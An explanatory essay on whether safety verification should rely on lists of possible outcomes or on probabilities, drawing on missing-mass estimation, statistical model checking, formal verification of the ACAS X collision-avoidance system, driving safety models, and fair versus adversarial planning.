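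In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) call knowing p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic settings. For example, chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and a program can read the bound off the text of a model written in the language of the verification tool PRISM. Kueffner and colleagues also quote the opposite view, that where uncertain forces such as error rates set the probabilities, engineers may know which transitions exist but have no lower limit on how likely they are. The designer of a household robot seems worse off than these engineers, with neither a complete list of outcomes nor a theory of how rarely a glass can break.

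The same gap limits what agents can learn about long-run goals. *Linear temporal logic* can express requirements on whole runs, such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter the stairwell". *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) reports earlier proofs that no algorithm can learn, from any fixed number of samples, to meet all such requirements nearly as well as possible. It attributes this mainly to the minimum transition probability, p_min, being unknown. The paper's own method takes p_min as given and uses it to learn the graph of possible transitions. The graph makes it possible to reduce any requirement in the language to reaching some states while avoiding others. The paper's algorithm for that simpler problem converges to the best achievable success rate, and the paper bounds how far the algorithm's policies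 fall short on average after a given number of attempts.

Without a p_min, one can still test whether a list of a given *length* could be nearly complete. Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2026), in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms*, imagine a collector who wants one specimen of every fish species in a lake and owns 10,000 jars. The collector can distinguish a lake with at most 10,000 species from one where any 10,000 species leave out at least 0.1% of the fish, but can't estimate the number of species, because any number of them may be too rare to catch. For n jars and a fraction ε, their test takes on the order of n·log(1/ε)/(ε·log n) samples. Wang (2026), in *Optimal Support Size Testing*, removes the factor log(1/ε), which reduces the number of samples to a known lower limit. The proof uses a constant of about 67 million, so the result describes how the number of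 samples grows but doesn't provide a practical test. A test like this could show a robot's designer that 200 listed outcomes are too few, but it wouldn't identify the missing ones. If the list passed, there could still be any number of unlisted outcomes with a combined probability below ε.

### How much probability is still unseen?

The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared. A designer needs it to apply the Hε bound to an incomplete list.

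The classic estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes not yet observed, is due to Good and Turing. It is the fraction of trials whose outcome occurred exactly once in the record. If six outcomes each occurred once in 3,000 trials, the estimate is 6/3,000, or 0.002. This works because an outcome that occurred once is absent from all the other trials, so the fraction measures how often a trial produced an outcome not seen in the rest of the record. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) notes that the expected value of the estimate from n trials equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 trials.

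In the glass example, the estimate is right on average but usually wrong for any one set of 1,000 grasps. There is a 37% chance that no glass breaks, in which case the estimate is zero but the true missing mass is 0.001. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one glass breaks, in which case the estimate is 0.001 but the true missing mass is zero, because the robot has now seen every possible outcome.

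These errors are small in absolute terms, and earlier work that Mossel and Ohannessian cite shows that the absolute error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks as data accumulate, whatever the distribution. But they prove that for *every* method of estimating the missing mass, there is a distribution on which the relative error does not vanish, meaning that the ratio of the estimate to the truth does not converge to 1. Their proof starts from outcomes that each have half the probability of the one before. It splits each of the rarer outcomes into two parts, with a quarter and three quarters of its probability, without revealing which part is which. Two distributions that differ in one of these splits can produce the same sample even though their missing masses have a ratio of 7 to 5. Any estimate based on that sample must then be wrong for at least one of them.

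The theorem shows only that the error exceeds 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, so it rules out a universal guarantee without showing that estimates are usually bad. The Good–Turing estimate does become accurate in relative terms if the probabilities fall off slowly, so that there are always many moderately rare outcomes. Word frequencies behave roughly like this, but a robot's failures may not, and a relative error in estimating them can have serious consequences. Missing masses of one in a million and one in ten thousand differ by less than 0.0001, but over 1,000 steps they allow failure probabilities of about 0.1% and 10%.

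For safety, an upper limit on the missing mass is again enough. Cohen and colleagues give one that needs neither p_min nor a limit on the number of outcomes. It applies to the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities, and so also to the missing mass, because the observed frequencies give unseen outcomes a probability of zero. The limit is the sum of the square roots of the observed frequencies, divided by √n, plus a confidence term, 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 9,000 *held*, 990 *slipped* and 10 *broken* in 10,000 grasps, the first term is 0.013 and the second is 0.041, so the limit is 0.054 with 95% confidence. If the designer knows that there are at most three outcomes, the earlier argument about groups limits the missing mass after 10,000 grasps to about 0.0005. Part of the difference arises because the limit from Cohen and colleagues covers errors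 in the whole distribution, but most designers would still gain a lot from knowing how many outcomes there can be.

### When a zero counts as an infinite error

Total variation distance counts a missing outcome as a small error if the outcome is rare, but *relative entropy* is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any outcome that can happen. Relative entropy is the average, over the true probabilities p, of the logarithm of p/q, where q is the model's probability for the same outcome. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, points out that relative entropy suits forecasting, where ruling out a possible event is a severe mistake. Relative entropy also underlies the usual training objective for language models.

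Raw frequencies do badly on this measure because they assign zero probability to every outcome not yet seen. Laplace's traditional fix is to add one to every count. With three listed outcomes and 1,000 grasps without a breakage, *broken* gets 1/1,003, which happens to be almost exactly right. After only 100 grasps without a breakage, it would get 1/103, about ten times too high. On average, the relative entropy of this estimate is at most about d/n, where d is the number of listed outcomes and n is the number of observations.

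Mourtada shows that the smallest error achievable with high confidence, rather than on average, is on the order of (d + ln d · ln(1/δ))/n. A modified Laplace's rule achieves this by adding the larger of one and ln(1/δ)/d to each count, so requiring more confidence can give unseen outcomes more probability. For three outcomes and a δ of 5%, the rule still adds one. For a δ of one in a million, it adds about 4.6, so 1,000 clean grasps give *broken* a probability of 0.0045.

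The proof that no method can do better uses the same reasoning as the limit of 3/n. Suppose that either one outcome always occurs, or some other outcome has a probability of ln(1/δ)/n. In the second case, there is a chance of about δ that n trials show only the first outcome, and the learner then can't tell the two cases apart. It also can't tell which other outcome might occur, so it has to divide a small amount of probability among all the others, which produces the factor ln d.

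Error also increases here when the learner isn't given the outcome set. If only s of the d listed outcomes can happen, a learner given those s outcomes could reach an error on the order of s/n after n observations. Mourtada shows that without this information, the error is larger by a factor of about ln(e·d/s), where e is about 2.718. For 200 possible outcomes among 100,000 listed ones, that factor is about 7. This increase is modest, but smoothing never identifies the outcome set. It gives a positive probability to everything on the designer's list, including things that can't happen, and zero probability to any outcome the designer forgot.

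### Known and unknown outcome sets in verification

Researchers in probabilistic verification have measured how much a known outcome set helps. In *statistical model checking*, a program runs a system many times and uses the results to bound the probability that the system reaches a goal or a failure. The program is given the possible transitions if the system is a grey box, but for a black box it is usually given p_min instead, a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur.

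In 2016, Daca, Henzinger, Křetínský and Petrov published a practical black-box method that needs only p_min, but it covers only systems without a choice of actions. For systems with a choice of actions, the earlier method based on p_min was purely theoretical, and on a model with 272 states it would have needed about 10^338 steps before improving its first estimate. Ashok and colleagues made it practical to check these systems by building a partial model from the observations. Their program subtracts a safety margin from the observed frequency of each transition. This leaves some probability unassigned, and the program assumes the worst about it when computing the lower limit and the best when computing the upper limit.

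In their example, an action leads either to the goal or to a dead end, and five trials reach the goal once and the dead end four times. With a permitted error of 10%, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the goal has a probability of at most 0.68. After 500 trials, the margin is below 0.05.

In a black box, the program also has to decide when the agent is stuck for good, because a single overlooked exit can change the long-run probability from 0 to 1. It treats a group of states as closed only after trying each relevant action ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) times without finding a way out, which is the same formula as for seeing a single outcome. That means six tries per action when p_min is one third and δ is 10%, and 2,995 when p_min is 0.001 and δ is 5%.

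Ashok and colleagues ran two versions of a program for 30 minutes on 16 test problems. The grey-box version was given the number of possible outcomes of each action, and the black-box version was not. The grey-box version narrowed the answer to a range of less than 0.01 on 15 problems. The black-box version got the range below 0.1 on only six and did not narrow it on five. On a model of a wireless network, the grey-box version found the exact answer, while the black-box version left a range of 0.87. The number of outcomes helps because the program can stop looking for more once it has found them all. Any unassigned probability must then go to one of the known outcomes, so the program no longer has to allow for an unknown outcome that is as good or as bad as possible.

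Kueffner and colleagues describe a way to turn a black box into a grey one. The program allots part of its permitted error, say half, to learning the outcome sets. For each action, it computes a lower limit on the probability of every outcome seen so far. Once these limits add up to at least 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another outcome. The test is simple, but the number of observations it needs depends heavily on how the program computes the limits. With Hoeffding's inequality, a common and very cautious formula, learning the three outcomes of the glass would take about 18 million grasps, compared with 9,900 for the plain count based on p_min.

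All these methods assume that the program can see exactly which state the system is in and which actions are available. They also need enough visits to each state that matters. Some earlier methods could start a trial in any state, but in practice a program often has to start each trial from the beginning. If a robot reaches a certain awkward position once in 1,000 runs, and a grasp from there breaks the glass once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that breakage.

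### Stopping when the answer looks good

Most statistical model checkers work in rounds. They collect data, compute ranges for the transition probabilities, and use them to compute a range for the answer. If that range is too wide, they collect more data and repeat. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most of the published correctness proofs for this procedure are wrong, because each round uses the full permitted error again.

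In a crude version of the mistake, an engineer tests a robot with a true breakage risk of 0.001 per grasp and will approve it after 3,000 grasps without a breakage. Whenever a glass breaks, the engineer throws the batch away and starts a new one. Each batch has only a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten batches passes.

Model checkers keep their old data, so their error grows more slowly, but it still grows. A 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time only at one sample size chosen in advance. The running average keeps fluctuating as samples are added, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, it will at some point fall outside any band whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kueffner and colleagues use this to prove that, for a wide class of standard intervals, there are true probabilities for which the interval is certain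 to be wrong at some sample size. A program that uses the interval to decide when to stop may stop at such a sample size.

The error seems to matter less in practice than in theory. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably give wrong answers, because the inequality's bounds are so loose. They cite earlier work showing that the same stopping procedure fails for some settings with the sharper Clopper–Pearson interval. So the old programs may often have been right, but their proofs don't establish this, and making the programs more efficient could have exposed the error.

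One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the rounds. Ashok and colleagues gave each round half as much as the one before, so that the total never exceeds δ. Their proof holds, although Kueffner and colleagues found a bug in how the original code divided the error. If the rounds are evenly spaced, halving shrinks the permitted error so fast that the intervals never narrow to zero, however much data arrives.

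Kueffner and colleagues instead use *confidence sequences*, which give an interval after every trial, with a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true value. The program can therefore stop after any trial. Their most efficient version directly bounds the average value of the next state, which is the quantity the planner uses, instead of estimating each transition probability separately. On their test problems, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the earlier state of the art, a corrected version of the 2019 method. These results are for grey boxes, but learning the outcome sets also relies on estimated probabilities, so better estimates speed up that step too.

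### Failures too rare to test for

Better statistics can't improve on the limit of 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 34 years, provided that nobody changes the system during that time. A changed system may fail in new ways, so the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero unless someone can argue that the change doesn't matter.

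Butler and Finelli made this case in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether developers could avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and relying on the versions not to fail together. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Testers can establish the first figure with a few thousand trials per version, but the second depends on the failures being independent. If the second version fails in one out of every ten cases where the first does, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Showing by experiment that the joint rate is below one in a million takes about three million uses without a joint failure, as many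 as it would take to test the combined system directly.

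## Which is easier for people to write down?

When a failure is too rare to test for, somebody has to put it into the model by hand. Naming the failure is usually much easier than saying how often it will happen. Anyone who has handled a glass can add *broken* to the list of outcomes without an experiment, but estimating how often the glass will break is much harder. Even in aviation, where investigators study every accident, some failures leave almost no statistics. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, which means roughly one collision every nine years. That is too few cases to learn how the risk depends on speed, altitude and angle of approach.

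Engineers can also describe outcomes by a physical limit instead of listing them. For example, "the other aircraft's vertical acceleration never exceeds a third of gravity" allows infinitely many flight paths. It covers a dive caused by a confused pilot, a faulty autopilot, a bird strike or something nobody has thought of, as long as the acceleration stays within the limit. To turn this limit into a probabilistic model, the engineer would have to say how likely each acceleration is and how that likelihood depends on what the aircraft was doing a second earlier.

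Writing down probabilities can take a lot of work. In *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, a 1996 paper that went online later, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (2013) added probabilities to CIRCA, a planning system that they tested on a flight simulator. The user had to sort the possible events into groups so that no state could match the conditions of two groups at once, then specify how each event's probability grew with time. The researchers kept to simple models with few features because "otherwise, we would probably still be building our knowledge base".

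### A list that never ends

The standard objection to outcome sets comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *Circumscription* (1980), he considers the conditions for crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A modeller can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost unusable, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. It applies to outcomes as well as conditions, because the action can turn out differently if a condition the modeller left out isn't met. If a rowlock may snap, then "adrift in the middle of the river" belongs on the list of outcomes for rowing.

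Naming an event doesn't always help, because its effects may be just as hard to list. Atkins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that flies into a tornado. The aircraft could lose any of its structural parts and end up at any altitude, pointing in any direction.

Every usable outcome set therefore depends on a judgement about what to leave out. McCarthy proposed a formal rule for making that judgement, which is to assume that nothing is wrong with the boat unless the known facts imply that something is. People plan this way, and it produces sensible plans. But a new fact can overturn any conclusion that depends on the rule, so a worst-case guarantee built on it holds only as long as nothing happens that the set left out.

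The objection applies to probabilities too. Someone who assigns 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 to the three outcomes of a grasp has also decided that nothing else can happen, since the numbers add up to one. They have to make the same judgement about which outcomes are possible, and estimate the probabilities as well.

### How engineers built and checked ACAS X

People wrote both kinds of model for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. It is the US Federal Aviation Administration's successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. Both systems watch for an *intruder*, another aircraft on a possible collision course, and issue an *advisory*, an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

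TCAS predicts a single future by extending both flight paths in straight lines and assuming that the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds. The designers of ACAS X replaced this with a probabilistic model, which Katz and colleagues describe. For vertical advice, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are horizontally close. At each step, the model draws the intruder's vertical acceleration from a normal distribution centred on zero. The pilot's delay is also random. A near collision carries a large penalty, and each advisory carries a small one because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them needlessly.

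A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each state and each advisory, it averages the costs of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the result in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The whole calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

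The designers could not estimate the risk of a near collision by replaying recorded flights, because near collisions are too rare. They fitted a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other to nine months of radar tracks, and used it to generate many artificial encounters. Across simulated and recorded encounters combined, ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. It did worse than TCAS in one situation: when two aircraft approached parallel runways side by side, it gave 38% more advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model that produced the table, which did not include parallel approaches. They had left these out because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake.

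### The check against a set of flight paths

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, wrote a second model, with no probabilities, to check the table's advice. They could not simply take the outcome set from the first model. A normal distribution gives every acceleration some probability, however violent, so in theory its outcome set contains manoeuvres that no aircraft can fly and no advice can counter. Their own model sets these limits:

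- Both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the intruder also keeps its vertical speed constant.
- The system knows all positions and speeds exactly.
- The pilot starts to follow an advisory within a stated delay, and until then may accelerate up or down by as much as a third of gravity.
- The pilot then accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of gravity or more, and afterwards keeps at least to that speed.

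A near collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To prove that an advisory prevents one, Jeannin and colleagues work out the flight path of a pilot who does the bare minimum. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and the system advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. A pilot who reacts at once and accelerates at a quarter of gravity reaches that speed after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. Every other permitted way of following the advice keeps the aircraft at least this high at every moment, so the advisory is safe if the intruder needs more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues derived a general formula for such safe regions and proved it correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

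They then compared the formula with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of the table's grid points. With a three-second delay, the table's advice failed the test at about 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where a different advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory could pass, such as those where two aircraft are already too close to avoid each other, so it is not a measure of safety.

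In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both kept their vertical speeds, they would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, about 10 seconds before they met horizontally. The table advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot obeyed immediately, the aircraft would level off and the intruder would descend to nearly the same height as they met. The table's estimate of when the aircraft would meet was inaccurate, which caused the error, and the designers began improving that part of the system.

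Many of the other failures were less serious, because the test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, while the real system can change its advice every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore allowed for one later correction. This reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. For the rest, they could not prove that any later advisory would restore safety after the first one, although a different first advisory would have led to a provably safe sequence.

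Even so, failing the test doesn't show that a collision would follow, because the formula guarantees safety wherever it holds but doesn't cover every safe situation. Jeannin and colleagues also point out that aircraft at high vertical speeds may be more likely to level off than to carry on, so the straight path in the test is sometimes unlikely. That defence of the table relies on probabilities, which the set-based model omits by design. A designer has to decide whether an unlikely path that ends in a collision is a fault, and the answer depends on which model they use.

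The proof covers the safe regions, but the comparison with the table was only a test. Between grid points, the system blends the neighbouring scores, and the advisory with the best blended score can be one that isn't the best at any of the neighbouring points. The comparison also ignored sensor errors and the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also checked the system, using probabilities. Their paper, *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, calculates how likely various undesirable events are under a model like the designers' own. Jeannin and colleagues object that such an analysis shares many of the original model's assumptions, as well as its errors from dividing continuous motion into steps. This seems right, because if the intruder's accelerations in the model are too gentle, both the table and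 the check will be too optimistic. The set-based check also makes strong assumptions, but different ones, so it had a chance of finding mistakes that a check based on the designers' model would miss.

The most doubtful of those assumptions is that the intruder flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed it by treating the encounter as a game between two players. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c. The pilot doesn't know what the intruder will choose, but can still avoid a collision by accelerating at c plus the quarter of gravity that the original proof needed. The gap between the aircraft then grows at least as fast as it would if the intruder flew straight, so the same safe regions apply. If c is a quarter of gravity, the pilot's aircraft must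 be able to accelerate at half of gravity. No proof of this kind is possible if the intruder can outmanoeuvre the pilot's aircraft.

The same paper helps explain why nobody verified the table directly. The table defines 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, with at least half a trillion cases to consider. A model of what aircraft can do is much smaller, and it doesn't change when the designers issue a new table.

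The limits were also much easier to write down than to reason about. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that generates the formula for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) shows how to transfer a safety proof to a modified system without redoing the whole proof, and applies this to ACAS X.

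The requirement that the pilot's own aircraft can accelerate at a quarter of gravity is easier to get wrong than the other limits. It may not hold if the aircraft's engine fails, and like any claim about what one's own machine can do, it is open to all of McCarthy's qualifications. The upper limits on the intruder still hold if the intruder's engine fails, and in general a limit on what the rest of the world can do covers many unforeseen faults.

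### Two ways to close a list

Where no physical limit is available, the modeller has to cut the list off somewhere, and CIRCA does this by probability. To guarantee that its plan avoids failure, the system schedules a reaction to every dangerous event, early enough to prevent the harm. If a plan has too many reactions to fit on the aircraft's computer, CIRCA discards all states below a probability threshold, along with the reactions they would need, and raises the threshold until the schedule fits. The tornado is among the first possibilities it discards. In another example, Atkins and colleagues consider landing gear that might fail at any point in a flight. Discarding that possibility at least halves the number of states the planner has to examine.

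The result is a worst-case guarantee that the plan avoids failure unless the aircraft enters a discarded state. The chance of that can be much larger than the threshold, because the threshold applies to each state separately. If CIRCA discards 500 states, each with a probability of 0.0001, up to 5% of flights may enter one. CIRCA also underestimates some probabilities, because when it finds another route to a state it has already processed, it doesn't update that state's probability. It can therefore discard states whose true probability is above the threshold.

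More worryingly, the threshold depends on how much the computer can handle, not on how much risk anyone has accepted. A slower computer would produce a plan that discards more states, but the stated guarantee would be the same. Atkins and colleagues reduce the danger by having CIRCA make a new plan when it recognises that the aircraft has entered a discarded state. Replanning may well save the aircraft, but the original plan no longer guarantees a reaction in time.

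In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007) describe a program that learns rules for stacking blocks in a physics simulator. A falling tower can leave the blocks in an enormous number of arrangements, so each rule lists a few common outcomes and groups the rest into a *noise* outcome. The rule includes a probability for noise but doesn't describe the state that follows.

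For the glass, such a rule might give *held* a probability of 0.90, *slipped* 0.099 and *noise* 0.001. This list is complete by construction, but noise could be anything, including a broken glass, so a worst-case planner would have to reject every grasp. To get a worst-case guarantee, a designer would have to delete the noise outcome, which is in effect what CIRCA does.

The planner can still give a probabilistic guarantee if it counts noise as failure. "Grasp until held" then fails with a probability of at most 0.00111, the same figure as when *broken* had a probability of 0.001. The designer needs only one probability for everything unlisted, and can put an upper limit on it by counting how often something unlisted happens. However, the stated risk of breakage is ten times too high if nine out of ten noise events only nudge the glass along the table. Counting noise as failure is still better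 for a probabilistic guarantee than discarding outcomes without adding up their probabilities, because the total includes every outcome.

### What other people may do

People are the hardest part of the world to model, whether with outcome sets or with probabilities. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and an instruction to descend from an air traffic controller. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that one crew was not complying and reversed its instruction to the other.

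A probabilistic model can include pilots who respond late or not at all, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that advice optimised for a pilot who always responds the same way can become less safe when real pilots deviate. Modelling the response as random helps, but is not always enough. Londner and Moss note that the usual response models treat all encounters alike, although pilots react differently depending on the encounter's geometry and the system's advice. Simulations with these models can therefore underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

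The first set-based proofs would not have covered Überlingen either, since they assume that the pilot complies within the delay and that the other aircraft flies straight. The game of Cleaveland and colleagues comes closer. It lets the aircraft whose crew obeyed treat the other crew as an opponent who may do anything within an acceleration limit. The modeler doesn't have to explain why a crew might follow the controller, or estimate how often crews do.

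Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recommend using sets to model people in general. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves how well the system meets the specification in that model. The world model has to handle both uncertainty that people can express as probabilities and *Knightian* uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, since a highly accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their world model would instead give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against every one.

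They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. One reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because such a system might have an accurate model that no person could read or check, and their approach needs one that people can trust. Their other main reply, which is stronger, is that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

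The difficulty with sets of behaviours is deciding how wide to make them. On an ordinary two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at the last moment, so a car that had to be safe against everything other drivers can physically do could not use the road. Standards for automated driving therefore restrict the set to behaviour that one can reasonably expect.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns such limits into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, it assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than B. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is u, the smallest safe gap is

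vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

The first three terms are the farthest that the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop. For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of one second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 111 metres. If the front car could also stop instantly, for instance by hitting a fallen tree, the last term would be zero and the gap would grow to 168 metres. Leaving the tree off the list allows the shorter gap, but the guarantee is then false whenever there is a tree.

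Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also guarantees less than the ACAS X proofs do. It aims only to ensure that the automated car never *causes* a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't avoid another car that steers into it.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate and how long they take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the values, which leaves the most consequential judgements to manufacturers and regulators. Some values have a physical basis, since tyre grip limits braking. Others, such as the longest response time to expect from a driver, come from observing people, and there will always be some drivers who exceed them. For those values, the modeller needs at least a rough probability that a driver will exceed the limit.

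### World models written by language models

Language models could do much of the writing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to write world models as *probabilistic programs*, which are computer programs that include random choices. People could read and check these programs, and the work would no longer depend on how many experts are available. How far to trust a world model would depend on how well it was checked. On their scale from 0 (no world model) to 5 (safety in all possible worlds), a world model that human experts have fully audited reaches level 3, whoever or whatever wrote it. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty, and they did not test the idea.

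Curtis and colleagues tried something similar in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025). A language model proposes short probabilistic programs, the system compares their predictions with recorded data, and the language model revises the programs. On small test problems and two search tasks with real robots, this method could work better than learning the probabilities from data alone or asking the language model to plan directly. The experiments compared whole methods, so they don't establish whether the language model was better at listing outcomes or at stating their probabilities.

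Lists of possible outcomes may be safer to ask people for than probabilities. A reviewer reading a program for the glass can notice that *broken* is missing and add it without any data, but can't tell by reading whether 0.001 should have been 0.0001. Data also expose a missing outcome far sooner than a wrong probability, by a factor of more than a hundred in the glass example. However, a reviewer can overlook the same outcome as the language model, particularly if both rely on the same written accounts of what usually goes wrong.

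## How do ignorance and chance enter each kind of model?

A modeller may list an outcome because it sometimes happens or because nobody knows whether it can happen, and the list looks the same in both cases. Suppose a robot has to get through a door, and its model lists two outcomes for a push, *open* and *closed*. If the door is sticky and each push has a 50% chance of opening it, the uncertainty comes from chance. If the door is an ordinary one with a 50% chance that somebody has locked it, the uncertainty comes from ignorance, because the lock already determines what a push will do and the robot can't see it. The probabilities for a single push are also the same, since *open* gets 0.5 in both cases.

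### Retrying only works against chance

Why *closed* is on the list makes no difference to a strong plan. Suppose the building has a back door that always opens, and the state records whether the robot has already tried the front. The plan "push the front door once, and if it stays closed, go round to the back" then gets the robot inside whether the front door is sticky or locked.

Without a back door, the robot can only "push until open". This plan qualifies as strong-cyclic because the model always contains a path from *closed* to *open*. On the sticky door, it succeeds with probability one and takes two pushes on average. On the door that may be locked, it works on the first push or not at all, so it fails half the time.

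The fairness assumption causes this failure. Aminof and colleagues describe the intuition behind it as trial and error with a finite amount of bad luck. The stochastic version of the assumption requires the actual door to have some chance of opening. If the door is locked, every push has zero chance of opening it, even though the robot gives *open* a probability above zero. Fairness is therefore an assumption about chance, and a modeller who lists an outcome out of ignorance has no grounds for making it. For the sticky door, *open* belongs on both the may and must lists described earlier, but for the door that may be locked, it belongs only on the may list.

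The same mistake can occur when an agent gathers information. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can listen to the radio to learn whether there is a blizzard. A planner that treats *blizzard* and *no blizzard* as two fair outcomes of listening will accept the plan "listen until the report is good". Goldman and Boddy saw the danger of an agent that dislikes what it hears, pretends not to have heard it and listens again. To prevent this, they added a rule that any step relying on the skier not knowing about the blizzard can use only the ignorance the skier started with.

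*Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996), which describes the Cassandra planner, gives the example of a faulty drinks machine that sometimes dispenses nothing even when the customer does everything right. Pryor and Collins model this with an *unknown precondition*, a condition that the planner can neither perceive nor affect. If it holds, a drink comes out. They call this definition subjective, because a planner that understood the machine's mechanism might be able to predict when it would work. Similarly, they say that somebody with perfect knowledge of the forces involved could predict a coin toss.

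If even a coin toss counts as ignorance of some condition, the important distinction for planning is whether that condition can change between attempts. In Cassandra it can, because each use of an action introduces a new source of uncertainty, independent of all the others. That is reasonable for a machine with a loose contact, but wrong for one that is out of order. Cassandra can also represent the second machine, because it treats uncertainty about the starting situation as the result of an imaginary "start" step. If the modeller puts the machine's condition there, every later attempt depends on the same unknown fact. Likewise, if the modeller puts the lock into the starting state, pushing a locked door has only one possible result. Pushing then never opens a locked door, so a planner would reject "push until open". But to choose where to put the uncertainty, the modeller has to know already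 whether the condition can change between attempts.

With the fair and adversarial labels in Rodriguez and colleagues' planner, the modeller can state this directly. In the simplest version, the planner checks a plan by working backwards from the goal. A state passes if it meets one of these conditions:

- It is a goal.
- Its action is fair, and at least one of the listed outcomes passes.
- Its action is adversarial, and all of the listed outcomes pass.

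If pushing is fair, the state *closed* passes because *open* is a goal. If pushing is adversarial, *closed* can pass only if it has already passed, so it never passes and the planner rejects "push until open".

One of their examples, recast here as a building, shows that these labels can decide whether a policy succeeds even when the outcome sets stay the same. A robot in a lobby takes a lift that stops at one of two floors. On either floor, it tries a door that leads to the office it wants to reach or back to the lobby. Only one policy is possible, and it succeeds if the doors are fair, even if the lift is adversarial, but fails if the lift is fair and the doors are adversarial.

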